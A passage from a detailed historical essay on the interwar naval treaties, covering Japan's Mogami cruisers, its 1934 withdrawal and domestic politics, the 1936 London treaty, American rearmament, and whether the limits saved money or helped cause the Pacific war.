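| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

The treaty also capped the number of heavy cruisers at eighteen for the United States, fifteen for Britain and twelve for Japan. Each destroyer could displace at most 1,850 tons, and each submarine, with a few exceptions, at most 2,000.

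Britain got more of the light cruisers it wanted, and the United States got more heavy ones. The Americans could exchange each of their last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light ones. Exchanging all three would have given them 338,998 tons of cruisers, almost exactly the British total of 339,000. In effect, the two governments had agreed on the exchange rate they lacked at Geneva, with a ton of heavy cruiser worth about a ton and a half of light cruiser.

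The American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, negotiated Japan's terms in private. Japan's navy had again demanded 70 per cent. It got 69.75 per cent across all four types combined, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, which mattered most to its plans.

Reed softened this by having the United States build slowly. It would finish fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935 and the last three no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. The treaty was to expire at the end of 1936. Until then the American total could not exceed 160,000 tons, so if Japan built up to its limit of 108,400, it would have about 68 per cent of the American tonnage. The 60 per cent ratio would take effect only after the treaty ended. Many Japanese officers still considered the terms a defeat, and the dispute over them set off a political crisis in Tokyo.

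France and Italy did not accept these caps, so the treaty had a safety clause. If a power outside the caps built ships that threatened one of the three, the threatened country could raise its own total after explaining why, and the other two could then add ships in proportion.

The London treaty cut nine more capital ships from the three battle fleets. One was the *Hiei*, a *Kongō*-class ship, which Japan could keep for training if it removed much of the side armour and some of the guns and boilers. After the limits ended, Japan rebuilt it as a battleship, so the night plan included all four ships of the class.

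### The *Mogami* class

Japan's twelve heavy cruisers, four of them well below 10,000 tons, used up its allowance for that type. Japan could still build 50,955 tons of light cruisers by the end of 1936. The naval staff decided to split this tonnage into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, according to Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*. The four larger ships became the *Mogami* class.

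The treaty separated light cruisers from heavy ones only by gun calibre, so a light cruiser could match a heavy one in size, armour and speed as long as no gun exceeded 6.1 inches. The naval staff asked for a cruiser with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, twelve torpedo tubes, a speed of 37 knots, and magazine armour that could withstand 8-inch shells. The staff also required that the navy be able to replace the triple turrets quickly with twin 8-inch ones.

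No designer could fit all this into 8,500 tons. Before the yards began work in October 1931, the calculated displacement was already 9,500 tons, 12 per cent above the declared figure, even though the designers had saved weight by welding much of the hull instead of riveting it.

The ships were also too weak. On trials the *Mogami*'s hull bent in slight seas. Soon after the first two ships entered service in 1935, a typhoon damaged them so badly that the navy stopped work on the other two. In 1936 the designers replaced many of the welds with rivets, strengthened the hull and added large bulges for stability. The ships now displaced about 11,200 tons, almost a third more than Japan had declared, and their speed fell to 35 knots.

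In 1939 and 1940 the navy installed the 8-inch guns. This broke no treaty, because the limits had expired at the end of 1936. Before then, a foreign attaché who counted the guns and measured their calibre would have found that Japan was complying with the rule on guns, which did not cover what the ship could carry later.

The change gave Japan sixteen heavy cruisers against the eighteen that the London treaty had allowed the United States, or 89 per cent by number instead of 67. The night plan's figure of seventeen depended on these conversions and on two later ships that Japan had also begun as light cruisers. The limit was meant to produce smaller ships, but it started a competition in big ones with small guns. The United States responded to Japan's advantage by building its *Brooklyn* class, large light cruisers that also had fifteen guns, and Britain enlarged its light cruisers too.

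### Small warships and land-based bombers

The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever weapons they carried. Ships of up to 2,000 tons were also exempt if they had no torpedoes, few guns and a top speed of 20 knots or less. These exemptions meant governments didn't have to count every patrol boat.

Japan used the 600-ton exemption to build torpedo boats armed almost as heavily as destroyers. They were dangerously top-heavy. One, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in March 1934, and the navy then had to check the stability of its other new ships. As a result, it lowered the upper works of all four *Mogami*-class cruisers.

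Neither treaty limited aircraft that flew from land. In the 1930s Japan's navy developed twin-engined bombers that could carry torpedoes far out to sea from airfields, so they needed no carrier tonnage. On 10 December 1941 such aircraft, flying from bases in Indochina, did the work of a battle fleet by sinking the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse*.

### How much of this did the treaty cause?

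Some of the auxiliary building would have happened without the treaty. Japan's large 1920 programme already included twelve cruisers, 32 destroyers, 28 submarines and two carriers, according to Fanning, so its navy had planned a big auxiliary fleet before the treaty capped its battleships. Japan also had its first 24-inch torpedoes by the time the treaty took effect.

France is an even clearer case, because by 1930 it had laid down more than a hundred smaller warships but had not used its right to lay down new battleships in 1927 and 1929. It built the smaller ships because it wanted them, not because the treaty stopped it from building battleships.

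The American record also counts against any simple rule that a cap in one area shifts the same effort to another. The shift happens only if a government is willing to pay for the substitute. The United States gave up more new battleships than any other country, and by Walsh's count it then built the fewest ships of other kinds.

The treaties had their clearest effect on the design of individual ships. The historian Stephen Roskill, whom Costlow quotes, blamed the Washington conference for a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers. He was probably right that it spread the 10,000-ton ship to navies that might have built smaller ones. But American designers had studied a 12,000-ton cruiser in 1920, and without a limit cruisers might have grown further. The 8,500-ton *Mogami* and the top-heavy *Tomozuru* are hard to explain without the treaties. The attempt to fit under a limit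 strained both designs so much that the ships failed at sea.

Technology probably did more than the treaties to turn navies toward aircraft. Britain had carriers by the end of the First World War, and in 1921 American bombers sank an old German battleship in a test. The Japanese admiral Nagano Osami said in 1945 that his navy had learned the importance of carriers mainly from the American navy, which suggests Japan was copying a rival's success as much as looking for a way around a cap. The U.S. Naval Institute gives the treaties more credit on the American side, where limits on bases and budgets pushed admirals to rethink how a fleet could cross the Pacific. The effects of the treaties and the low budgets are hard to separate, since Congress would have kept budgets low anyway.

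### Did the powers spend less?

Japan's naval budget fell by more than half after the treaty. It was 499 million yen in 1921–22, according to Dutch naval papers in Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022), and 238 million in 1924, according to a budget in HKInTexts, an online archive. By then the navy took about 15 per cent of Japan's national spending, the Admiralty told Parliament (Hansard, 1925), compared with almost a third in 1921. The British navy took about 7 per cent, though one member objected that interest on Britain's huge debt made such percentages misleading.

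Spending on new ships and their weapons gives a better idea of the competition. The British government published the figures for both countries in Hansard's *New Construction (British Empire and Japan)*.

| Financial year beginning | Britain (£ million) | Japan (million yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 5.0 | 273.3 |
| 1922 | 3.7 | 225.3 |
| 1924 | 7.3 | 88.0 |
| 1927 | 11.2 | 90.0 |
| 1930 | 6.3 | 81.6 |

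Japan spent about 950 million yen on new ships over the nine years after 1921–22, compared with about 2,460 million if it had kept spending at the 1921 rate. So the cruisers, submarines and destroyers that worried foreign admirals cost far less than the battleship programme they partly replaced.

Only part of the saving came from the treaty. In November 1921, three months before the signing, Japan's government cut the navy's request for 1922–23 from 479 million yen to 394 million. After the 1923 earthquake, it also had to rebuild Tokyo and Yokohama. Even without a treaty, Japan could not have kept up its 1921 naval spending for long.

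Britain saved money compared with its 1921 plans, although its annual spending on new ships more than doubled between 1921 and 1927. Spending started low because Britain had built very little just after the war. In 1921 it was about to start four capital ships, which would have cost at least £26 million even at the price Lord Lee gave Parliament for the smaller treaty battleships. The two battleships it built instead cost roughly £15 million, out of about £76 million that it spent on new ships of all kinds in the ten years from 1922.

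The U.S. Congress cut the navy's budget for 1923 by $100 million. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, historians now generally agree that the treaties reduced defence spending without ending the rivalry between the navies.

The savings did not last. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt set aside $238 million from a job-creation fund, and the navy used it to build 32 ships. The following year Congress authorised construction up to the full treaty limits. The United States was so far below those limits that it could expand its navy for years without exceeding them.

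## Why did Japan withdraw, and what happened after the limits ended?

Japan ended the treaty because much of its navy had never accepted a smaller fleet than America's, and by 1934 nobody in the government would overrule the admirals as Katō Tomosaburō had in 1921. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 and left the talks on a replacement treaty on 15 January 1936. The limits expired at the end of 1936, and Japan then secretly began work on the largest battleships ever built. The United States responded slowly, but in July 1940 Congress authorised more new tonnage in one law than the treaties had allowed the entire American navy. Japan attacked in December 1941 partly because its leaders expected those new ships to leave Japan's navy far behind.

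### How a power could leave

Under Article XXI of the treaty, a power could call a conference if it thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. But the five powers could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement, so a dissatisfied power could not force a change.

Article XXII let a power at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended. Each power judged for itself whether the war affected its naval defence, and it only had to notify the others. A power that suspended its obligations still could not turn scrapped ships back into warships or seize ships that its yards were building for other countries. The remaining powers would then try to agree on temporary changes, and if they failed, any of them could suspend the limits too. Japan did not use this article when its army seized Manchuria in 1931.

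Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. A power could end it on that day by giving two years' notice. Otherwise, the treaty would continue until two years after some power gave notice. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five, which made sense because each had accepted its cap only in return for the others' caps. The powers also had to meet within a year of the notice, which gave them a chance to agree on something else before the limits expired.

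### The quarrel in Japan's navy

According to Costlow, on the day Japan accepted 60 per cent at Washington, Katō Kanji was in tears, shouting that as far as he was concerned war with America had started. He spent the next decade trying to reverse the decision. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes growing opposition to arms limits among officers, particularly in the Naval General Staff, while the leaders of the Navy Ministry supported the limits. Historians call the opponents the fleet faction and the supporters the treaty faction. Katō Tomosaburō, who had led the treaty's supporters, became prime minister in 1922 but died the following year, and nobody of equal standing replaced him.

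The factions fought openly over the London treaty of 1930. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's cabinet had decided to demand 70 per cent of the American tonnage, both in heavy cruisers and in auxiliary ships overall, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. When it became clear that Japan would not get this for heavy cruisers, Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, argued for rejecting the treaty. Hamaguchi thought rejection would start a naval race that Japan could not win. Emperor Hirohito told Hamaguchi to make every effort to conclude a treaty quickly, and Katō gave way. The argument led to a fistfight within the Japanese delegation in London, the U.S. Naval Institute reports.

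After the signing, the quarrel became constitutional. Japan's constitution made the emperor supreme commander of the army and navy, and the chiefs of staff advised him on military operations without going through the cabinet. The cabinet controlled the budget and foreign policy. It was unclear whether the cabinet or the chiefs of staff should decide how large a fleet Japan needed. Katō's supporters claimed that the government had usurped the emperor's right of supreme command by signing over the objections of his chief of staff. If they were right, no cabinet could agree to naval limits without the staff's consent.

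Some civilian politicians supported this claim. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* lists Inukai Tsuyoshi, who led the opposition Seiyūkai party, among the treaty's opponents. It also lists Admiral Tōgō, who had approved the 60 per cent ratio in 1921. Hamaguchi still got the treaty ratified on 2 October 1930. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died of his wounds the next year.

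Inukai became prime minister in December 1931. On 15 May 1932 young naval officers murdered him, and Japan had no full party cabinet again until after the Second World War, according to the National Diet Library's *5.15 Incident of 1932*. Meanwhile, Katō's allies drove the treaty's supporters out of influential navy posts. Time's *Japan All Honorable Men* reports that a student with a dagger in his sleeve came to the door of Admiral Takarabe, who had helped negotiate the London treaty, and that naval officers "nodded approvingly".

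### The notice and the walkout

The army's seizure of Manchuria in September 1931 had already damaged the agreements that supported the naval limits, because it violated Japan's promise in the Nine-Power Treaty to respect China's territory. When the League of Nations refused to accept the conquest, Japan announced in March 1933 that it would leave the League. Article XXIII of the naval treaty, however, allowed Japan to withdraw. An American telegram of December 1934, published by the U.S. State Department, warned against condemning Japan for something it had "a legal right to do".

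In July 1934 Japan's naval leaders approved a policy of abolishing the ratios, and the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, prepared to take it to the cabinet. Papers Past's *Naval Policy* reports that they also wanted the British and American fleets to shrink towards the size of Japan's. Talks in London that autumn made no progress. The Privy Council, which advised the emperor, passed its resolution on ending the treaty on 19 December. Senior naval officers joyfully radioed the news to their squadrons and bases, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934).

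Japan's ambassador, Saito, delivered the notice in Washington ten days later, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. In an accompanying statement, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he said that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. He added that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement".

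The conference that Article XXIII required opened in London on 9 December 1935. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single maximum for the largest navies. It wanted this limit to be low, and especially strict for ships it considered offensive. If the limit had been 315,000 tons of capital ships, which was Japan's allowance under the Washington treaty, the United States and Britain would each have had to give up 210,000 tons of their allowances, or six full-sized battleships. If the limit had been 525,000 tons, Japan could have built six more.

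Davis, the chief American delegate, rejected this on 15 January 1936. He argued in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that equal fleets would not make the countries equally secure, because security also depended on distances, coastlines, bases and overseas possessions. With equal fleets, he said, a country in a naturally strong position would have far more ships than it needed for defence. He offered instead to cut every fleet in proportion. The Japanese delegation withdrew the same day.

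The delegates were arguing about who would dominate the western Pacific. By the three-to-two rule that Japan's planners used, equal fleets would have left both countries safe from invasion across the ocean. But Davis was right that equality would have given Japan control of its own region. The United States could no longer have defended the Philippines or put pressure on Japan over China.

### Why Japan's government gave in to the navy

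Japan's navy had wanted at least 70 per cent since 1921, and every government until 1930 had made it accept less in at least some types of ship. To explain the withdrawal, we therefore need to know why a government finally agreed with the navy. The date of the notice is little help, because the treaty would have lasted until the end of 1936 even if Japan had given notice in 1931.

The navy had military reasons to leave. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that the limits endangered Japan's security by the mid-1930s, so opposing them was part of the navy's job. The London treaty would reduce Japan's relative strength in heavy cruisers as the last American ships entered service. Yet Fatton also holds that the government overreacted to a limited American threat, according to Meiji University's summary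 in *Workshop with Dr. Lionel Fatton* (2017). Both claims can be true if the navy planned for what the American fleet could do and the government neglected how American leaders were likely to use it.

The navy's doctrine called for a 70 per cent ratio, but in 1934 Japan demanded equality. National pride explains the difference better than doctrine does. In November 1934 Matsudaira Tsuneo, who had negotiated the cruiser compromise four years earlier, told Davis that Japanese resentment of the ratio really came from the American Immigration Act of 1924. That law barred Japanese immigrants, and the Japanese saw the smaller fleet as the same judgement of racial inferiority. President Roosevelt dismissed this as "a smoke screen".

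In *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, Oh (2025) quotes this exchange and points out that humiliation alone does not easily explain the withdrawal. Japan had suffered its worst racial insults by 1924, including the rejection of its proposal for racial equality at the Paris peace conference in 1919, yet it attended the Geneva talks in 1927 and signed the London treaty in 1930. Oh argues that Japan's leaders had accepted a smaller navy in order to belong among the "civilised" powers, and that the Depression then discredited this policy along with the rest of their programme. This account fits the dates well, but the Depression would have weakened the party governments even if nobody had changed their mind about status.

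Political violence and the navy's privileges made it harder to refuse the admirals. Fatton blames flaws in civil-military relations that dated from the nineteenth century. The navy could also bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister and refusing to supply another. Its leaders also tried to influence public opinion, and *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity, finds that the navy directly entered the public debate from mid-1933.

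However, the armed forces did not yet run the country. The prime minister in December 1934 was Okada Keisuke, an admiral who had supported the London treaty in 1930. According to *Democratic Backsliding and Party System in Interwar Japan*, historians generally agree that the political parties lost almost all their influence only in the summer of 1937. Okada's relatively moderate government ended the treaty because it was unwilling to oppose the navy on the issue.

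Money had also stopped being a strong argument for limits. In the 1920s finance ministers thought that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s many politicians thought the opposite, since government spending, even on warships, seemed to help economies recover, the U.S. Naval Institute notes. Takahashi Korekiyo, by then finance minister again, still opposed large increases and told a newspaper that he would resist more naval spending even if Japan left the treaties, The National Interest reports. Rebel soldiers killed him on 26 February 1936, six weeks after the walkout.

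Leaving the treaty looked safe to Japan because the United States had not built up to its limits. Japan had built close to its own, so by the early 1930s its fleet had about 80 per cent of the American tonnage. According to Maurer and Maurer, Japanese naval leaders decided that America's wealth would matter little if its politicians would not spend it on ships. Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, similarly wrote in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had based its policy on the belief that the United States would never build up to treaty strength.

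This explains Japan's confidence better than its wish to leave. As long as the Americans failed to build, the treaty put Japan at little disadvantage, and the actual ratio of its fleet to the American one was better than the ratio its navy had asked for. It would fall to the treaty ratio only if the Americans built their full allowance, which Congress authorised in March 1934. A Japanese admiral could therefore object to the limits whether or not he expected the Americans to build.

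Grew predicted that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments" and would compromise once it saw that the Americans were serious. He thought the country could not afford a race, since the armed forces already took about 47 per cent of a budget of 2.19 billion yen. Japan did not compromise, and even the enormous American programme of 1940 did not bring it back to negotiations on naval limits.

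The best explanation for Japan's withdrawal is that the government was too weak to refuse the naval staff's long-standing demand for a higher ratio. Pride raised that demand from 70 per cent to equality, and America's empty shipyards made equality seem affordable. Britain and the United States did little to change Japan's mind. Their leaders stayed away from the conference, and the U.S. Naval Institute quotes a *Washington Post* editorial that found "no cause for excitement" in the walkout.

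### Germany's new ships

Germany was never a party to the Washington treaty. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its new armoured ships to 10,000 tons, on the assumption that they would be useful only for coastal defence. In 1929 Germany laid down the *Deutschland*, which officially met that limit but carried six 11-inch guns, enough to make it a capital ship under the Washington definition. It had the range to raid trade across the Atlantic, and it was more powerful than most cruisers and faster than most battleships.

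A ship built outside the treaty restarted battleship construction among the treaty powers. France replied with the *Dunkerque*, a fast battleship of 26,500 tons. Italy then laid down two battleships of a declared 35,000 tons in 1934, and France started one of the same size the following year.

In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have a fleet 35 per cent the size of the British Commonwealth's. That share of Britain's Washington allowance for capital ships came to 183,750 tons, more than the 175,000 tons allowed to France. Britain did not ask for French consent. The agreement limited the German fleet when the Treaty of Versailles no longer could, but it gave the French another reason to distrust ratios.

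Germany made the system harder to save, but it did not cause Japan's withdrawal, since Britain signed the agreement with Germany six months after Japan gave notice. Britain had accepted a limit for Japan of 60 per cent of its own when no strong enemy fleet existed in Europe. By 1935 a British fleet large enough to face Japan in Asia might also have had to guard against Germany at home, so Britain could not have given Japan equality even if it had wanted to.

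### The London treaty of 1936

Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936 that set no limits on total tonnage. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), Davis told the Senate that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the existing limits and ratios. He hoped that a less rigid treaty would last longer.

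The new treaty limited the size and guns of individual ships. Capital ships could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 14 inches, while carriers could displace up to 23,000 tons, 4,000 fewer than before. The signatories also had to tell one another each year which ships they planned to build, and wait four months before laying them down.

Since Japan might ignore all this, the treaty included "escalator clauses" that let the signatories raise the limits together:

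- If any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, the maximum would go back up to 16 inches.
- If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, a signatory could exceed them too, after telling the others how far it meant to go.

Japan refused the 14-inch limit, so the maximum rose to 16 inches. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships and kept them to avoid delay. The United States switched to 16-inch guns for the *North Carolina*, although its designers had planned the armour to withstand 14-inch shells.

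In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan declined to answer. The governments had no proof that it was building larger ships, but its silence was enough to trigger the clause. In June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons, which was still below the tonnage of the battleships Japan was building.

Davis's more flexible treaty did not last. Britain abandoned the naval limits when it went to war with Germany in September 1939.

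### Two years' notice and four years of building

Japan's naval staff asked for designs of a battleship with 18-inch guns in October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. This did not violate the treaty, which limited ships but not designs. The yard at Kure laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, and its sister ship *Musashi* followed at Nagasaki in March 1938.

The *Yamato* displaced about 64,000 tons by the treaty's measure, 83 per cent more than the old limit. Its designers hoped each ship could defeat several American ones. They also reasoned that American battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal, whose locks were 110 feet wide, and that a ship narrow enough to do so could not carry such heavy guns. The plan depended on secrecy, which would give the Americans less time to respond. At Nagasaki, where foreign consuls lived near the harbour, the yard hid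 the *Musashi* behind rope screens.

The Washington treaty's replacement rules allowed about three years for building a battleship. Most of the ships begun soon after the limits expired took longer.

| Battleship | Keel laid | Completed or in service | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *King George V* (Britain) | January 1937 | December 1940 | 47 months |
| *North Carolina* (United States) | October 1937 | April 1941 | 41 months |
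| *Yamato* (Japan) | November 1937 | December 1941 | 49 months |
| *Iowa* (United States) | June 1940 | February 1943 | 32 months |

The 24-month notice period was therefore shorter than the time needed to build any of these ships. But a power that gave notice could not lawfully lay down extra battleships until that period ended, so its rivals could respond during both the notice period and the building time. The *Yamato* entered service seven years after Japan's notice. If Japan had cheated by starting the ship on the day it gave notice, the ship would have been about half finished when the limits ended, and the other powers would still have had two years to respond.

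Britain used the notice period to prepare designs and order guns, and it laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty expired. The United States had the same notice but started its first new battleship ten months later.

### American rearmament

President Roosevelt's first naval programmes stayed within the treaty limits. Arms Control Wonk notes that even in 1936 American plans did not aim to reach full treaty strength until 1942. Maurer and Maurer write that Roosevelt kept holding back after the walkout because he hoped to draw Japan into new negotiations. He changed his policy because of war in China and Europe, and Congress then authorised new ships faster than the yards could build them.

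| Law | Date | Combat tonnage authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Vinson–Trammell Act | March 1934 | Up to the treaty limits, about 1,186,000 tons in all |
| Naval Act of 1938 | May 1938 | About 265,000 tons more |
| Naval Expansion Act | June 1940 | 167,000 tons more |
| Two-Ocean Navy Act | July 1940 | 1,325,000 tons more |

The treaties had allowed Japan about 763,000 tons of warships in the capped types. The Two-Ocean Navy Act, which Congress passed a month after France fell to Germany, added 1.7 times that amount to the American navy, including 385,000 tons of capital ships and 200,000 tons of carriers. Japan could not match this expansion with a few giant battleships.

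However, Congress still had to fund the authorised ships, and the yards had to build them. Japan's leaders knew that most of the new fleet would not be ready before 1943.

### The window of 1941

Japan's navy calculated that its strength would be about 70 per cent of America's at the end of 1941, 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The 1941 figure matched the ratio the navy had demanded in 1921. Some historians argue that Japan attacked when it did because its chances would only get worse as the ratio fell.

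A Japanese government document of September 1941, quoted by Costlow, supports this argument. It warned that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would eventually have to surrender "without a fight". The argument holds even if Japan's leaders did not expect victory, as long as they believed that war was likely anyway or that a stronger United States would later impose terms they could not accept. An American promise not to use its future strength would have been hard to believe. *Planning for War*, an article on Japan's army staff officers, argues that the officers knew they could not win and went to war regardless.

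Oil probably mattered more to the exact date of the war. The United States cut off Japan's supply in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the navy had fuel for perhaps two years. Without the embargo, Japan might have waited in the hope that Germany would win in Europe. It could also have considered a temporary retreat to get the oil back if the American building programme had not been under way. Together, these pressures made delay look worse than war. Japan could also have withdrawn from China, but its leaders would not give up what the army had won there.

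Costlow argues that the limits helped create this opportunity and that slow American rearmament then kept it open. But the limits had expired five years earlier, and the United States could have built more ships under them than it did. The fall to 30 per cent came from the race that followed. If the treaties had stayed in force and both navies had built to their limits, Japan would have had about 64 per cent of American tonnage in 1944. Katō Tomosaburō had argued in 1921 that a ratio would restrain the Americans more than it restrained Japan, and the navy's own 1941 forecast supported his argument.

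## Did the treaty do more good than harm?

The treaty probably did more good than harm, and most of the good came in the 1920s. The cap on battleships held while the treaty lasted, and it spared Britain and Japan a naval race that neither could easily afford. The treaty did not prevent war in 1941, but nobody has shown that it caused the war. The most serious charge against it is that it left the United States too weak to deter Japan, but Congress was much more responsible for that weakness than the treaty was.

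Opinions of the treaty have changed with the times. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, the historian Ernest May recalls that commentators in the 1920s admired Hughes's boldness and criticized later negotiators for lacking it. Naval officers had objected from the start that a country should size its fleet by the threats it faces, and in the 1930s many people came to agree. Harold and Margaret Sprout, who published the first serious history of the conference in 1940, thought that it had prevented an arms race but encouraged false hopes. During the Cold War, opponents of nuclear agreements cited the naval treaties as a warning, and people still argue about the treaties in those terms.

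Costlow, a recent critic, argues that the treaty weakened deterrence by discouraging rearmament. In 1991, Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the Naval Academy, defended the treaties as largely good for the United States. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his work, the naval historian John Jordan does not think the treaty was disastrous for any country that signed it.

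### What would the powers have built without it?

Any verdict depends on what would have happened without a treaty, and estimates of Japan's strength in that case differ widely.

| Basis of the estimate | Japan's fleet as share of the American |
|---|---|
| Ships built and under construction in 1921 | 55% |
| Ships "of fighting value", by the Admiralty's count of 1922 | 56% |
| Modern capital ships in 1928, by an Admiralty forecast | 67% (16 against 24) |
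| Tonnage in 1928 if all three powers finished their programmes | 90% |
| The treaty's final allowances | 60% |

Hoffman uses the lowest figure, and the historian Thomas Buckley, writing in Goldstein and Maurer, uses the highest. If Hoffman is right, the treaty gave Japan slightly more relative strength than it would have had anyway, but if Buckley is right, it cut Japan's relative strength by a third.

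Buckley's figure holds only if Japan finished all sixteen ships of its eight-eight plan while the United States started nothing beyond its 1916 programme. Japan almost certainly could not have finished them in the 1920s, given the strain on its budget and the cost of rebuilding after the 1923 earthquake. Before the conference, Japan's naval leaders had considered cutting the plan to eight battleships and four or six battlecruisers. Japan could probably have sustained a slower arms race, though.

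The United States might not have finished its programme either. Buckley writes that Harding's government seriously doubted whether Congress would pay for it. But John H. Maurer estimates in the same volume that the three most complete battleships might have been ready within eighteen months. After another year's work, five more battleships and two battlecruisers would probably have been more than half built. If the United States had finished those ten ships, and Japan had finished the two battleships and two battlecruisers in its yards, Japan would have gained four ships and the United States ten, a worse ratio for Japan than the treaty's.

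A looser treaty was also possible. Maurer points out that most officials expected any agreement to let the United States complete its 1916 ships. Britain was resigned to building at least eight capital ships in reply, and perhaps twelve. He compares such a treaty to the American–Soviet agreements of the 1970s, which allowed both sides to deploy many new nuclear weapons. Hughes's plan achieved a great deal compared with that alternative.

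The historian Corelli Barnett, whom Maurer quotes, thought Britain should have built its new ships and renewed the alliance with Japan. He called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history". But Britain would then have been competing with the richest country in the world while relying on Japan to protect its Asian empire. If Japan had turned hostile, Britain would have needed a second fleet. In 1919 Admiral Jellicoe recommended keeping sixteen capital ships in the Pacific, which he estimated would cost £14 million a year to run, more than Britain spent on all its new warships in 1927.

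### Was the cap kept?

None of the five powers built a forbidden battleship while the treaty was in force. Japan and Italy exceeded the size limit on cruisers, but Hoffman finds no sign that the extra tonnage decided any battle. He attributes Japan's early victories in the surface battles around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons.

Compliance with a limit proves little if the government never wanted to exceed it. The carrier figures show that the cap restrained Japan but not the United States. In 1936, by Hoffman's count, Japan had 79,000 tons of carriers out of an allowance of 81,000, so it could not lawfully build another large one. The United States was more than 50,000 tons below its own, much higher limit and could have built several.

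This is good evidence for Hoffman's claim that the treaties held Japan back more than its rivals. He adds that in 1930–31, after the London treaty, Japan's building programmes for smaller warships fell to their lowest level since the war. That drop is harder to attribute to the limits, because the government was also cutting spending in the Depression.

### Did it save money?

Japan clearly saved money, although part of the saving would have come without a treaty. The American saving is much less certain. Buckley calls it a complex question that no historian has yet answered.

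The United States avoided the cost of finishing, crewing and repairing the ships it gave up. But the replacements it had to build in the late 1930s cost slightly more, though they were also more powerful. It also paid to close or shrink shipyards after 1922, and later to reopen them and train new workers. American naval spending stayed at around $350 million a year through the 1920s. The historian William Braisted suggests that the money saved on battleships went largely to the two big carriers and to naval aviation.

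Hoffman says that American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level after the treaty. This comparison exaggerates the treaty's effect, because 1918 was a war year and spending would have dropped sharply anyway.

A better comparison is with the race that the treaty stopped. The journalist and naval expert Hector Bywater thought the German and British race before 1914 was "a mere bagatelle" beside the programmes of 1921. Britain's planned battlecruisers would have displaced 48,000 tons each, putting pressure on the other navies to match them. Maurer concludes that the cruiser competition of the 1920s was far cheaper than that race would have been.

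### Why was the American navy so far below its limits?

Critics of the treaty often point to the state of the American fleet in the early 1930s. The U.S. Naval Institute (1966) gives the figures for the end of 1933.

| American warships | Tons |
|---|---|
| Allowed by the treaties | 1,186,000 |
| In the fleet | 1,038,660 |
| Of these, past the treaties' age limits | 330,110 |
| Of these, still within the age limits | 708,550 |

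The fleet was at 88 per cent of its allowance counting old ships, but only 60 per cent without them. It would have needed another 477,450 tons of modern ships to reach full strength.

The treaties caused some of this shortfall by banning new battleships until the end of 1936. But more than half of it was in types that the United States was free to build or replace. The London treaty allowed the country 202,700 tons of destroyers and submarines, and practically all of its existing ships of those types were past their age limits. It had also left roughly 69,000 tons of its carrier allowance unused.

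In 1927 the US Navy's General Board proposed building one 13,800-ton carrier a year for five years, which would have used up exactly the 69,000 tons of carriers the treaty still allowed the country. President Coolidge approved the plan, but according to *Carrier Evolution IV*, an online history of carriers, Congress authorised only one ship, in February 1929.

Congress was reluctant to spend on the navy even before the treaty. In 1919 it rejected President Wilson's request for a second large building programme and slowed work on the first. It also cut spending on sailors to well below what the navy thought it needed to man its existing ships. Walsh records that in 1932 the Senate voted 44 to 21 to build up to the treaty limits, but the House did not act. Hoffman writes that President Hoover requested no new ships in his four years in office.

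Henry Stimson, Hoover's secretary of state, later blamed "Congress and the President, supported by the public" for the missing ships, and said the London treaty was not responsible. Arms Control Wonk quotes him in defence of the treaties. Stimson had led the American delegation in London, so he had a reputation to protect, but the votes in Congress support his account.

The United States could have paid for a larger fleet. In early 1934 TIME put the cost of building up to treaty strength at $750 million to $1 billion over seven years, or roughly $107 million to $143 million a year. Buckley thinks the country could have afforded $100 million or more a year on top of its naval budget throughout the 1920s, and notes that Americans had spent about $3 billion a year on alcohol before Prohibition.

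Critics also argue that the treaty changed what Congress would pay for. Costlow, citing Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), says that legislators hesitated to buy ships that the next conference might limit or scrap. Walsh wrote that the treaty "lulled" the country to sleep with the idea that America should disarm first as an example to others.

The events of 1927–29 partly support this argument. After the Geneva conference failed, Coolidge asked for fifteen heavy cruisers, and Congress agreed in 1929. Buckley describes the programme as largely an angry response to the failure. On that account, Congress was more willing to build when an agreement looked unlikely. Coolidge's request also let the government suspend the programme if another conference met, so the hope of a treaty could delay ships that no treaty banned.

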